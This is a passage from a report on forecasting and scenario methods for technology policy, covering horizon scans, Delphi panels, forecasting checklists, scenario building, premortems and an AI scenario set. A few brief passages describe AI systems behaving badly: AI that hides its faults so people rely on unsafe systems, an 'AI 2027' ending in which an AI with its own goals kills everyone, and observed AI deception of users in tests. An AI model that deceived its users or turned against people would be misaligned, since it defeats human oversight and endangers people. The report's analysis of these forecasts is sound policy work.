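If a strict scorer, whose marks average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, gives an issue 900, the z-score is 2. If a generous scorer, whose marks average 800 with a standard deviation of 100, gives it the same mark, the z-score is only 1. The organisers averaged the z-scores and kept the top 41 issues. In the 2017 scan, participants could also choose to keep an issue that was about to be cut, and they kept two.

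Before the workshop, at least two participants researched each remaining issue as its "cynics". Twenty-five of the 38 participants then met in Cambridge in October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue did not speak until three others had. Everyone then scored the issue again in private, and the 20 issues with the highest scores made the final list.

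Eleven of those 20, including four of the final top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the original scorers missed the workshop, so some of the movement may reflect their absence. Recalculating the first ranking using only the scores of the 25 who attended would separate the two effects, though it would not show whether the second list was better.

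The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74. The result is encouraging, but nine proposals picked at random would do at least as well about one time in seven.

One of the 20 was the engineering of microbes for agriculture, a field that includes the wheat bacterium from earlier sections. The entry describes possible benefits for soil and plant health and warns that large-scale use could create openings for malicious interference. An official who read it in 2020 could have started working out what to ask on a permit form, years before the first application arrived, though a ministry could not decide on a licence from one paragraph like this.

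### How the picks fared

After ten annual scans, the conservation group reviewed the 15 topics it had chosen in 2009. The review, *Ten Years On*, found widespread effects from five of them, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Another six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good result for an exercise with a budget of £9,000 a year. But the group was assessing its own work, and it judged the topics by their development in scientific papers and the news. A stricter test would also follow the candidates that the panel rejected, because if most of those had grown in importance too, the panel's choices would have added little. The test would also count important developments that nobody proposed, or whose consequences the panel missed. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity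 conservation in South Africa* acknowledges a miss of this kind. Before Covid-19, the team's 2020 scan identified the risk of diseases that jump from animals to people, but the team did not consider how a pandemic might affect conservation.

Vague wording makes it easier to claim that a prediction succeeded. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues review six picks from 2016 and report that one of them, the rise of artificial superintelligence, has developed rapidly. Their evidence is mostly that conservationists now use AI for tasks such as identifying species and processing sound recordings. These uses have changed conservation work, but they don't show that superintelligence is emerging. They also accept that it is impossible to know whether naming an issue in a scan affected what happened to it.

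Predicting when an issue will matter is harder than predicting which issues will matter. The 2017 scan listed human genome editing among the issues most relevant within five years. A year later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. But the scan placed adaptable vaccine technologies for pandemics more than ten years away, and by spring 2020 developers were already working on Covid-19 vaccines using technologies first applied to influenza, SARS and Ebola.

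A scan is also a poor guide to the most serious problems, because its organisers look for unfamiliar ones. The 2026 conservation panel left out cuts to research and aid budgets because these were already happening and widely known. Officials therefore need another source of information on well-known dangers.

### The Delphi method, round by round

Horizon scans borrow private scoring and repeated rounds from the Delphi method, which researchers at the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. A Delphi panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds a facilitator tells the members how the group answered. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a senior or stubborn colleague to dominate.

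Suppose the agriculture ministry asks eight experts when half the country's wheat will depend on the engineered bacterium. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic procedure, which would run as follows:

1. The experts write down what they think will matter, such as fertiliser prices or the rules for organic farming. The facilitator turns their answers into a questionnaire.
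2. Each expert gives a year. The facilitator sends back the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts revise their answers if they wish. Anyone outside the middle range may have to explain why, still anonymously.
4. The facilitator repeats the last step until the answers stop changing much, then takes the median or mean as the group's forecast.

Three rounds of set questions are usually enough for an expert panel. In one study that Rowe and Wright review, accuracy improved until the third round and then fell, while in another it improved until the fourth. They suggest panels of 5 to 20 people with different kinds of expertise, though the few experiments on panel size found no clear difference between groups of 3 and 11.

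Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people working separately in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. However, only five of the 12 favourable studies reported significant improvements, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better only under some conditions, or by margins that could have been chance. Compared with ordinary group meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods.

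Most of these experiments used students, who were often asked questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Someone who knows little about Jupiter may sensibly move towards the group's average, but an expert with good reasons for an unusual view may not. In one study, panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions concerned their own field and less accurate when they did not. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts are better at judging the present state of something than at predicting how it will change. Kemp and colleagues mention a more encouraging result from real forecasting, where a long-term Delphi on health care was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

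The type of feedback the facilitator gives matters a good deal. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants only the group's averages and others only the reasons behind the estimates. Participants who saw reasons changed their answers less, but their changes tended to make them more accurate. Those who saw averages changed their answers more but did not become more accurate.

### A median that nobody believes

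Now suppose four of the ministry's eight experts answer 2029, because they expect fertiliser prices to soar. The other four think farmers will take a generation to trust the bacterium, and they answer 2049. With eight answers, the median lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth:

(2029 + 2049) ÷ 2 = 2039

None of the experts believes the median forecast of 2039. If the ministry plans for that year, it will be ten years late if the group predicting 2029 is right and ten years early if the group predicting 2049 is right. The median also depends heavily on who is invited. Adding a ninth expert who says 2029 would move it to 2029, while adding one who says 2049 would move it to 2049.

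More rounds could hide the problem. If the facilitator sends back only the median, 2039, several experts may move towards it without having heard any argument for it, and the final report may then show agreement. Rowe and Wright warn against using extra rounds to force consensus when people have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. The ministry would learn more from all eight answers and the reasons for them, because it could then ask what each group expects to happen to fertiliser prices over the next two years.

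### Looking for disagreement

A policy Delphi is designed to study such disagreements. Murray Turoff proposed this version of the Delphi method in 1970 for questions with no single correct answer, such as which policies a government should adopt. The facilitator tries to learn which options participants favour, what they assume and where they disagree. This is one practical way to gather material for the plural and conditional advice that Stirling recommends.

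In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study how Europe governs AI. They invited 203 experts in 2024, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in all. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

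In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, ranked some priorities and explained their answers. The second round focused on specific policies. The experts wanted several things they did not expect to get. For example, 86% considered strong global institutions for AI desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. About four-fifths expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

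The experts also rated what would keep European rules useful as AI changes. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 84% calling it important. Fewer said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology (61%) or of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision (50%). This is awkward for the European Commission, which has relied heavily on flexible wording and sandboxes to keep its rules from going out of date. The panel included almost nobody from industry, but this is less of a problem for these ratings than for the finding that 80% opposed industry self-regulation.

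Ojanen and colleagues found less open disagreement than they had expected, possibly in part because of how they measured agreement. They added together the shares of respondents who chose the two most popular neighbouring answers on a five-point scale. For example, when 41% thought severe safety restrictions on large AI models unlikely and another 41% chose the middle option, they recorded a "high" consensus of 82%, even though half of those respondents had not taken a side.

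In the written comments, one expert criticised the definitions in the EU's AI Act as too broad and ambiguous, while others thought that looseness would help the law last. Experts praised citizen participation in the comments but put it last when they had to rank it against other priorities. A minister who saw only the rankings or only the comments would misjudge how much the panel cared about it.

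The study also left out a useful part of the Delphi method, which is showing experts opposing arguments and letting them revise their answers. Its second-round questionnaire referred only to general findings from the first, and seven of the 19 respondents were new. The new respondents added more opinions, but nobody can tell whether a good opposing argument would have changed an expert's position.

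### Checklists for forecasters

Forecasters use checklists on their own work too. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) offers one with 28 guidelines, all derived from the rule "be conservative". The rule means that a forecast should fit everything known about the past and present, even if that implies a large change. The guidelines include hiding the purpose of a forecast from the people making it, asking them to write down reasons they might be wrong, and combining independent forecasts.

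The original paper on the Golden Rule of forecasting reports that following a guideline reduces error by 31% on average. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), a reply to critics, warns that a single violation is likely to increase error by 44%. The two figures describe the same difference. If following a guideline cuts the error from 100 to 69.4, ignoring it raises the error from 69.4 back to 100, an increase of 44%.

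The average gives a guideline tested in one paper as much weight as a guideline tested in 14. Grouping the guidelines by amount of evidence, and taking the same kind of average within each group, gives less impressive results.

| Papers that measured the effect | Number of guidelines | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 5 | 20% |
| Two to four | 5 | 31% |
| One | 10 | 35% |
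| None | 8 | Unknown |

The largest claimed gains have the least evidence behind them, as we would expect if some of the single results were due to chance. A forecaster also can't add the gains together. If all 20 measured effects were independent and applied to the same forecast, following every guideline would remove more than 99.9% of the error. Armstrong and colleagues don't claim this, and many of their guidelines apply only to particular kinds of forecast. The best-supported advice is to combine forecasts. Combining forecasts from several independent judges cut error by 15% across ten papers, and combining forecasts from different methods also cut it by 15% across 14 papers.

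*Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary published alongside the article, gives two cases in which the rule fails and argues that forecasters should not apply it automatically. A checklist can also mislead people who use it to judge someone else's forecast. Armstrong and colleagues cite an audit which found that the United Nations climate panel had violated 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles, and they call the panel's methods invalid. Yet the planet has kept warming broadly as climate models projected. This kind of audit can show that forecasters ignored the auditors' rules, but the forecasts must be compared with outcomes to show whether they were wrong.

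### How forecasts of AI have done

Some AI forecasts can now be checked against results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The median AI expert also gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of organised argument did little to bring the two groups closer, and extra rounds would likewise do little for the ministry's divided panel.

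The medal is weak evidence about which group forecasts better. Many forecasts about AI depend on how fast it improves, so one surprise can make dozens of them wrong at once. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look skilled when progress is rapid. Still, both groups thought the medal very unlikely, so they erred in the same direction.

### Rules that depend on a date

Legislators often have to guess when a technology will arrive, because a law takes years to write and bring into force. Suppose the ministry needs three years to prepare rules for widespread use of the bacterium. If it works back from the panel's median of 2039, it will start in 2036. If the four experts who said 2029 are right, the rules will be ready ten years after the farmers needed them.

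A government that times its rules to the median forecast will be late about half the time, even if its forecasters are unbiased, because the median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. It will be late more often if forecasters tend to expect progress later than it comes, as both groups did with the mathematics medal.

Officials could instead ask for the date by which the experts see a one-in-ten chance of the technology arriving, and finish the cheap, reversible preparations by then. For the bacterium, these might include training inspectors, measuring the current condition of the rivers and drafting the rules. Officials can time costly restrictions by something they can observe, such as the share of wheat fields already using the bacterium. Doing everything early would also have a drawback, because rules written twenty years ahead may fit the technology badly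 when it arrives.

Officials also should not subtract a few years from every forecast about AI. Forecasters have seen the same results as everyone else and may already be predicting earlier dates, so a further correction could make the forecasts too early. A ministry can check for this by asking the same people the same questions every year and publishing their answers alongside the actual outcomes.

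## Building scenarios and testing whether they help

The agriculture ministry's eight experts split between 2029 and 2049, so their median of 2039 was a date none of them expected. A scenario planner would keep both dates and build a story around each. Officials could then see how a draft rule works if fertiliser prices soar within a few years, or if farmers take a generation to trust the bacterium. Because there are endless possible stories, scenario methods are mostly ways of choosing a few that differ in ways that matter.

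### Two axes and four stories

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s, using it for his accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the idea in the late 1960s. One of their leaders, Pierre Wack, recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that they had shown managers a future of scarce, expensive oil before the 1973 oil shock. Shell is reputed to have coped with the shock better than its rivals, though much of the evidence comes from people who worked on the scenarios.

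Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team, popularised a simple method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Planners list the forces that could shape the future and rank them by importance and by uncertainty. They pick two that rank high on both, called critical uncertainties, and draw them as crossing axes. Then they write a story for each of the four quadrants. A force that is important but predictable, such as rain washing soil into rivers, goes into all four stories.

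For the wheat bacterium, the ministry might choose the price of fertiliser and the number of suppliers.

| | Several companies sell the bacterium | One company sells it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fertiliser stays cheap** | Farmers try it and lose interest, but stray strains persist in the soil | Sales disappoint, the company fails, and nobody remains to answer for its bacterium |
| **Fertiliser triples in price** | Rival strains spread quickly, and inspectors cannot tell whose strain is in the river | Most of the country's wheat depends on one supplier, and the ministry cannot withdraw the licence |

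The bottom right corner closely resembles the 2041 story from the start of this report. The other corners raise problems that the story does not, such as who pays to monitor the rivers after the supplier goes bankrupt, and whether each strain needs a genetic tag. The axes have to be fairly independent. If expensive fertiliser always drew rival companies into the market, the bottom right corner could not happen and the ministry would need a different axis.

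In *Researching the future*, Selin, Lambert and colleagues (2023) used this method to explore human genome editing up to 2040. They interviewed 30 experts for an hour each, wrote 52 cards describing forces that might matter, and sent the cards to the participants in a two-day online workshop. The participants added forces of their own and voted on which were most significant and most uncertain. After debating several pairs of axes, they chose one for whether power is concentrated or dispersed and another for whether private or public interests drive the technology. They then wrote timelines with invented headlines to make each story coherent.

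Private interests dominate two of the four stories. In "Wild Frontier", risky experiments multiply under patchy local rules, and in "Winner Takes All", merged technology and genomics firms serve a global elite. Public interests guide the other two, but these also have problems. In "Slow and Steady", rogue actors spread disinformation, and in "Safety First", a patient may have to travel abroad for treatment.

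Selin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on who takes part and on having a skilled facilitator, and that experts find it hard to speculate about things they cannot know. Reducing the future to two axes also leaves out anything that neither axis covers. For example, the organic grower's dispute with the neighbour is missing from the wheat table, and it will be missing from the stories too unless someone remembers to add it.

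### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. Planners list the possible states of each factor, form every combination, and strike out those whose states contradict each other. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science combined this method with expert workshops to produce scenarios for AI in 2030. More than 70 experts from government, universities and industry contributed.

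The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) groups 27 uncertainties into five factors: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each factor has two extreme outcomes, such as controlled or open access, which gives 32 combinations.

The team then checked whether each outcome was compatible with each outcome of the other factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes because each factor has two, which makes 40 judgements. The team kept a set of five outcomes only if all ten of its pairs were compatible.

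Checking outcomes in pairs saves work because it is much easier to decide whether two things can happen together than whether five can. Five factors with two outcomes each need 40 pairwise judgements, which is more than their 32 combinations, but the saving grows with the number of factors. Ten such factors have 1,024 combinations and need only 180 pairwise judgements.

Suppose the judges rule out four of the 40 cells. These vetoes are invented, but they show how quickly the list shrinks.

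| Pair that the judges rule out | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Low capability with high use | 24 |
| High use with unsafe systems | 20 |
| Unsafe systems with high global cooperation | 16 |
| High global cooperation with open access | 13 |

The first veto removes the eight of the 32 combinations that contain both low capability and high use. The second pair also occurs in eight combinations, but the first veto has already removed four of those.

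The real exercise also left 13 combinations. Experts voted for five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each. At this stage the team brought back intermediate outcomes by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor. The team had checked whether combinations were plausible but did not try to pick the five most likely.

Judges can easily veto a pair of outcomes that could occur together. One of the office's later scenarios combines the lowest score for security with a high score for adoption. Companies and governments are racing one another and the AI hides its faults, so people rely on it even though it is unsafe. It would seem reasonable to veto that pair on the grounds that people avoid products they cannot trust. Before vetoing a pair, the judges should therefore try to write a story in which both halves are true.

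Checking factors in pairs can also miss a contradiction that appears only when three are combined. Very capable AI may leave most jobs unchanged if few firms use it, and widely used AI may leave them unchanged if it is weak. A scenario in which AI is both very capable and widely used, yet most jobs are unchanged, is harder to believe, but it would pass the check because each pair of factors is plausible.

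The five scenarios leave out new British policies so that officials can test their own ideas against each one, and none describes a largely benign future. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow and people keep their jobs.

### What changed in June 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set. The team separated the effect on jobs from the use of AI, making six factors, and rewrote the evidence and all the stories. They defined the ends of each axis as 1 and 5 on the five-point scale that the 2023 edition used to score its finished scenarios. A high score means more of the factor in that column, so a 5 is good for security and bad for jobs.

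| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are only approximate. A comparison at the end of the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

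The office says it used the same method as before, but its account of the update covers revised factors, new evidence, workshops and peer review, and mentions no second round of elimination or voting. Repeating the check with six factors would have required 60 judgements on 64 combinations if each factor had two outcomes, or 375 judgements on 15,625 combinations if the team used all five points of the scale. The team seems instead to have revised the old set, since four of the new scenarios have a clear predecessor. The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

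Revising an old set of scenarios is sensible when the main uncertainties have not changed, but it can leave gaps that a new search might have filled. In 2023, two scenarios had the highest capability score, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with 4. The office merged them into Take-Off, which has a security score of 1. A department that wants to prepare for very rapid progress with reasonably safe systems now has no scenario for it. It also cannot tell which of Take-Off's problems come from the speed of progress and which from poor security.

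### How soon the lowest setting went out of date

The office's lowest capability setting describes the slowest progress it considered plausible by 2030. In it, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs or learn continuously once deployed". The office added that even these systems would be substantially more capable than those of June 2026.

Five months later, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture in theoretical computer science known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the table has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* in its bottom row, then:

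determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a vast number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that make it quick to compute. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs would grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows.

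Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum of roughly e raised to the power (log n)^(4/3) steps, leaving out a constant. For large enough *n*, this exceeds any fixed power of *n*. For example, n¹⁰⁰ equals e raised to the power 100 × log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its result is slightly weaker, but it still settles the conjecture. The true number of steps may be far higher than either minimum, since the best known method takes about 2ⁿ. A computer has checked versions of both proofs.

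Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this result the most important in his field of the year so far. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts had seen it as a necessary step toward settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Whether the AI worked "autonomously" depends on what the word means. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that an internal version of its model Claude discovered the proof, wrote the paper and produced the computer-checked version, while researchers helped improve the presentation. By that account, Claude solved the problem autonomously, though a person had posed it 47 years earlier. If the office meant that AI would not choose its own research questions, this proof does not contradict it. On the more natural reading,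 that "autonomously" refers to solving the problem, AI had already passed the lowest setting for 2030 in at least one field.

The rest of the setting may last longer. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, and the office expected AI to beat experts in such "verifiable" fields even if progress slowed. Its examples at the lowest setting were software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it added mathematics only at a capability score of 3. The proofs show little about whether AI can learn continuously after release or handle open-ended work such as negotiation.

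The 2023 edition had the same problem. Its lowest setting for 2030 limited AI to "call and response" with human oversight. By June 2026 the office was describing increasingly autonomous agents, and it cited an estimate that the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time had grown from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had also all underestimated progress.

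A scenario can still be useful when one of its lower limits is outdated. In Slow Burn, law, distrust and unreliable systems keep firms from giving AI much freedom, and that could still happen with much better AI. But a department that tests a research policy against Slow Burn would be planning for AI that is in some ways weaker than what already exists. The office could reduce this problem by reviewing the lowest settings every few months, without rewriting the stories each time.

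### A single story with dates

In April 2025, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 it far exceeds human ability. In one ending, people slow down and keep control, while in the other a race continues until an AI with its own goals kills everyone.

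*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so readers can check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. They scored each measurable prediction by the pace of actual progress, with 1 meaning the predicted pace and 0.5 meaning half that pace. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

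At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if the slower pace continued, the transition from automated programming to superhuman AI would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before accounting for AI's own contribution to research, they expected progress to slow somewhat further as growth in computing power and staff slowed.

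The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging all the predictions individually, instead of first grouping them by subject, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors considered this a worse measure, but someone who wanted to show that the story was nearly on time could have chosen it. The authors were assessing their own work, although others have reached similar results. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) describes an independent tracker that split the story into 66 testable claims and put progress at about 70% of the projected pace.

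According to the same summary, MIT Technology Review found the story largely right about AI companies' revenue, data centre spending, and AI's skill at coding and hacking, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects. Those errors matter to a government because it needs to know how people and institutions will respond. A close match on computing power and revenue makes the story's timetable more credible, but does not test whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

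The British scenarios would be much harder to score for accuracy. They range from a marked slowdown to a takeoff, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several, so almost any outcome in 2030 would resemble at least one of them. This matters little for a tool meant to test plans. "AI 2027" makes claims that readers can prove wrong, but it follows one path almost to the end. It doesn't explore what happens if progress stalls in 2026 or if a third country takes the lead.

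### How detail changes people's estimates

The linguist Emily Bender dismissed "AI 2027" as "Big Tech fan fiction", Newsroom America reports. A scenario can acceptably be fiction, but a well-told story can seem more likely than it is. Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all ten happening is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%.

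In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The chance of both cannot be higher, because every future with both events also includes a suspension.

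The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to picture. Scenario writers supply such reasons on purpose, because a story without causes would be useless for planning. These reasons help officials think through a possible future, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is.

Philip Tetlock tested experts for this effect in work described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to estimate the chances of various futures, including Quebec leaving Canada, before and after they worked through scenarios. Imagining each future in detail raised its estimated probability, so that their estimates for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas usually made better forecasts than those committed to one big theory, but they were more prone to this error.

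Suppose an official gives the bacterium a 70% chance of modest use, a 20% chance of covering the country and a 10% chance of failing in the market. After a day of vivid stories, the official's figures are 70%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% and gives 54%, 27% and 19%, but the stories have still moved 16 percentage points from the ordinary outcome to the dramatic ones.

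Such a shift does harm if the official's first estimates were good, but it might help if the official had been too sure that little would change. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in mathematics might have come closer after spending a day imagining how it could win one. Tetlock's results are a good reason not to use scenario workshops to produce probabilities, but they do not show that the workshops make plans worse.

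Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported experiments in which management students estimated uncertain quantities as ranges, and gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios. People usually make their ranges too narrow, and the true value often falls outside a range they were 90% sure would contain it. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias, the persuasive power of stories, to correct another, overconfidence. But wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value more often and are still narrow enough to be useful, and the students' answers mainly show that they felt less sure.

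Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied people closer to real decisions in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015). They asked freight transport experts to judge possible infrastructure investments. A scenario tended to raise the experts' opinion of an investment that would be useful in that future and lower their opinion of one that would not. After using scenarios, the experts also leaned more towards flexible options. These effects resemble what scenario planners promise, but they also mean that whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which projects look good. The study could not show whether the experts' new preferences were wiser, because that would have taken decades.

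### The premortem

A premortem is a much shorter exercise that also relies on imagination, but uses it to find flaws in a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before the ministry issues its licence, the team imagines that it is 2031 and the licence has been a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. Someone who would hesitate to criticise the minister's plan can speak freely, because everyone has been asked to assume that it failed.

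Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify correct reasons for it by 30%. He was citing *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events. Participants produced more reasons when the outcome was certain than when it was merely possible, and whether the event was set in the past or the future mattered much less. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they correctly predicted what would go wrong, so the experiment does not support the popular claim about correct reasons.

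Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). Students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and those who ran a premortem lost more confidence in it than those who listed its strengths and weaknesses, or only its weaknesses. As with Schoemaker's wider ranges, losing confidence helps people who had too much of it, but the result does not show that they went on to write a better plan. Still, a premortem takes about an hour, so even a modest benefit would make it worthwhile. A full set of scenarios can take a year, so stronger evidence is needed to justify it.

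### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to much speculation about technology in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing about nanotechnology, where ethicists were debating brain implants and radical human enhancement that nobody knew how to build. Their arguments, he thought, often began with an "if" and then forgot it. Applied to the bacterium, such an argument might run as follows:

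1. If scientists could extend the bacterium to every crop, one company could control the world's food.
2. Such control would be intolerable.
3. Governments must therefore decide now who may own it.

By the third step, a remote possibility has become an urgent problem. Nordmann's main complaint was that such speculation wastes people's limited time for ethical concern. Officials who spend that time on the ownership of every crop on Earth may neglect the river beside the trial field. Speculation can also help the technology's promoters, because people debating whether a product would be too powerful take for granted that it will work.

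Selin and colleagues describe similar worries in bioethics, where critics say that ethicists have paid too little attention to what is technically feasible and that science-fiction fears could hold back useful research. They propose bringing scientists, lawyers, ethicists and companies together to challenge each other's assumptions. This should remove some impossible scenarios. But experts can also misjudge what is feasible, and in AI they have often been too cautious. If planners in 2023 had discarded every development that most experts thought unlikely by 2026, they would have discarded some that happened.

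Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that an issue's importance depends on what is at stake as well as how likely it is, so a remote danger may deserve some attention now. The Collingridge dilemma supports her argument, because a technology may be hard to change by the time its effects are certain.

Nordmann could answer that large enough stakes would justify worrying about anything, since no one can prove that a given catastrophe is impossible. It is fair to warn that the size of an imagined harm shouldn't settle the argument. Officials can also consider how long the preparation would take and what it would cost. Adding a withdrawal clause to the licence takes an afternoon, so the ministry can do it even for a danger that may never come. Negotiating a treaty on the ownership of all crops would take years, so officials should ask for evidence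 that the extended bacterium is possible before they begin.

Scenario writers could also address his point about the forgotten "if" by marking which parts of a story have already happened, which follow from current trends, and which need a discovery that nobody has made. For Take-Off, they could separate AI systems that deceive their users in tests, which researchers have observed, from a system that secretly controls critical infrastructure, which they have not. Readers could then see how much of the story depends on an "if", and the writers could reclassify items as evidence arrives.

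### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope, as do many planners in Shell's tradition. If one scenario is labelled 60% likely and another 5%, officials will probably plan for the first and ignore the second, which defeats the purpose of writing both.

Climate scientists disagreed about whether scenarios should come with probabilities after the UN climate panel published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 without saying which were more likely. Climate models using these scenarios projected between 1.4 and 5.8 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100. Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely the top of such a range is, and that if experts refused to say, users with less knowledge would make up their own probabilities. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović,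 who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that future emissions depend on human choices, and that scientists could not estimate the likelihood of those choices as they would a physical quantity. They thought that giving a figure would suggest knowledge nobody had.

This repeats the disagreement between Bayesians and Stirling about whether to put a number on deep uncertainty, but scenarios add a technical problem. The probability that a detailed story will come true in every particular is close to zero, so knowing it does not help officials. The five British scenarios also overlap, so 100% cannot be divided among them. The office says that the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another.

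Officials can avoid both problems by attaching probabilities to simpler claims. The office sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated sharply by 2030. If someone defines the boundaries between these outcomes, only one can be true. A panel could estimate the chance of each, and officials could still use the detailed stories to work out what their department would face. Publishing the estimates separately from the stories would slightly reduce the effect of vivid details on the probabilities, though a panel that had just read Take-Off could still be influenced by it.

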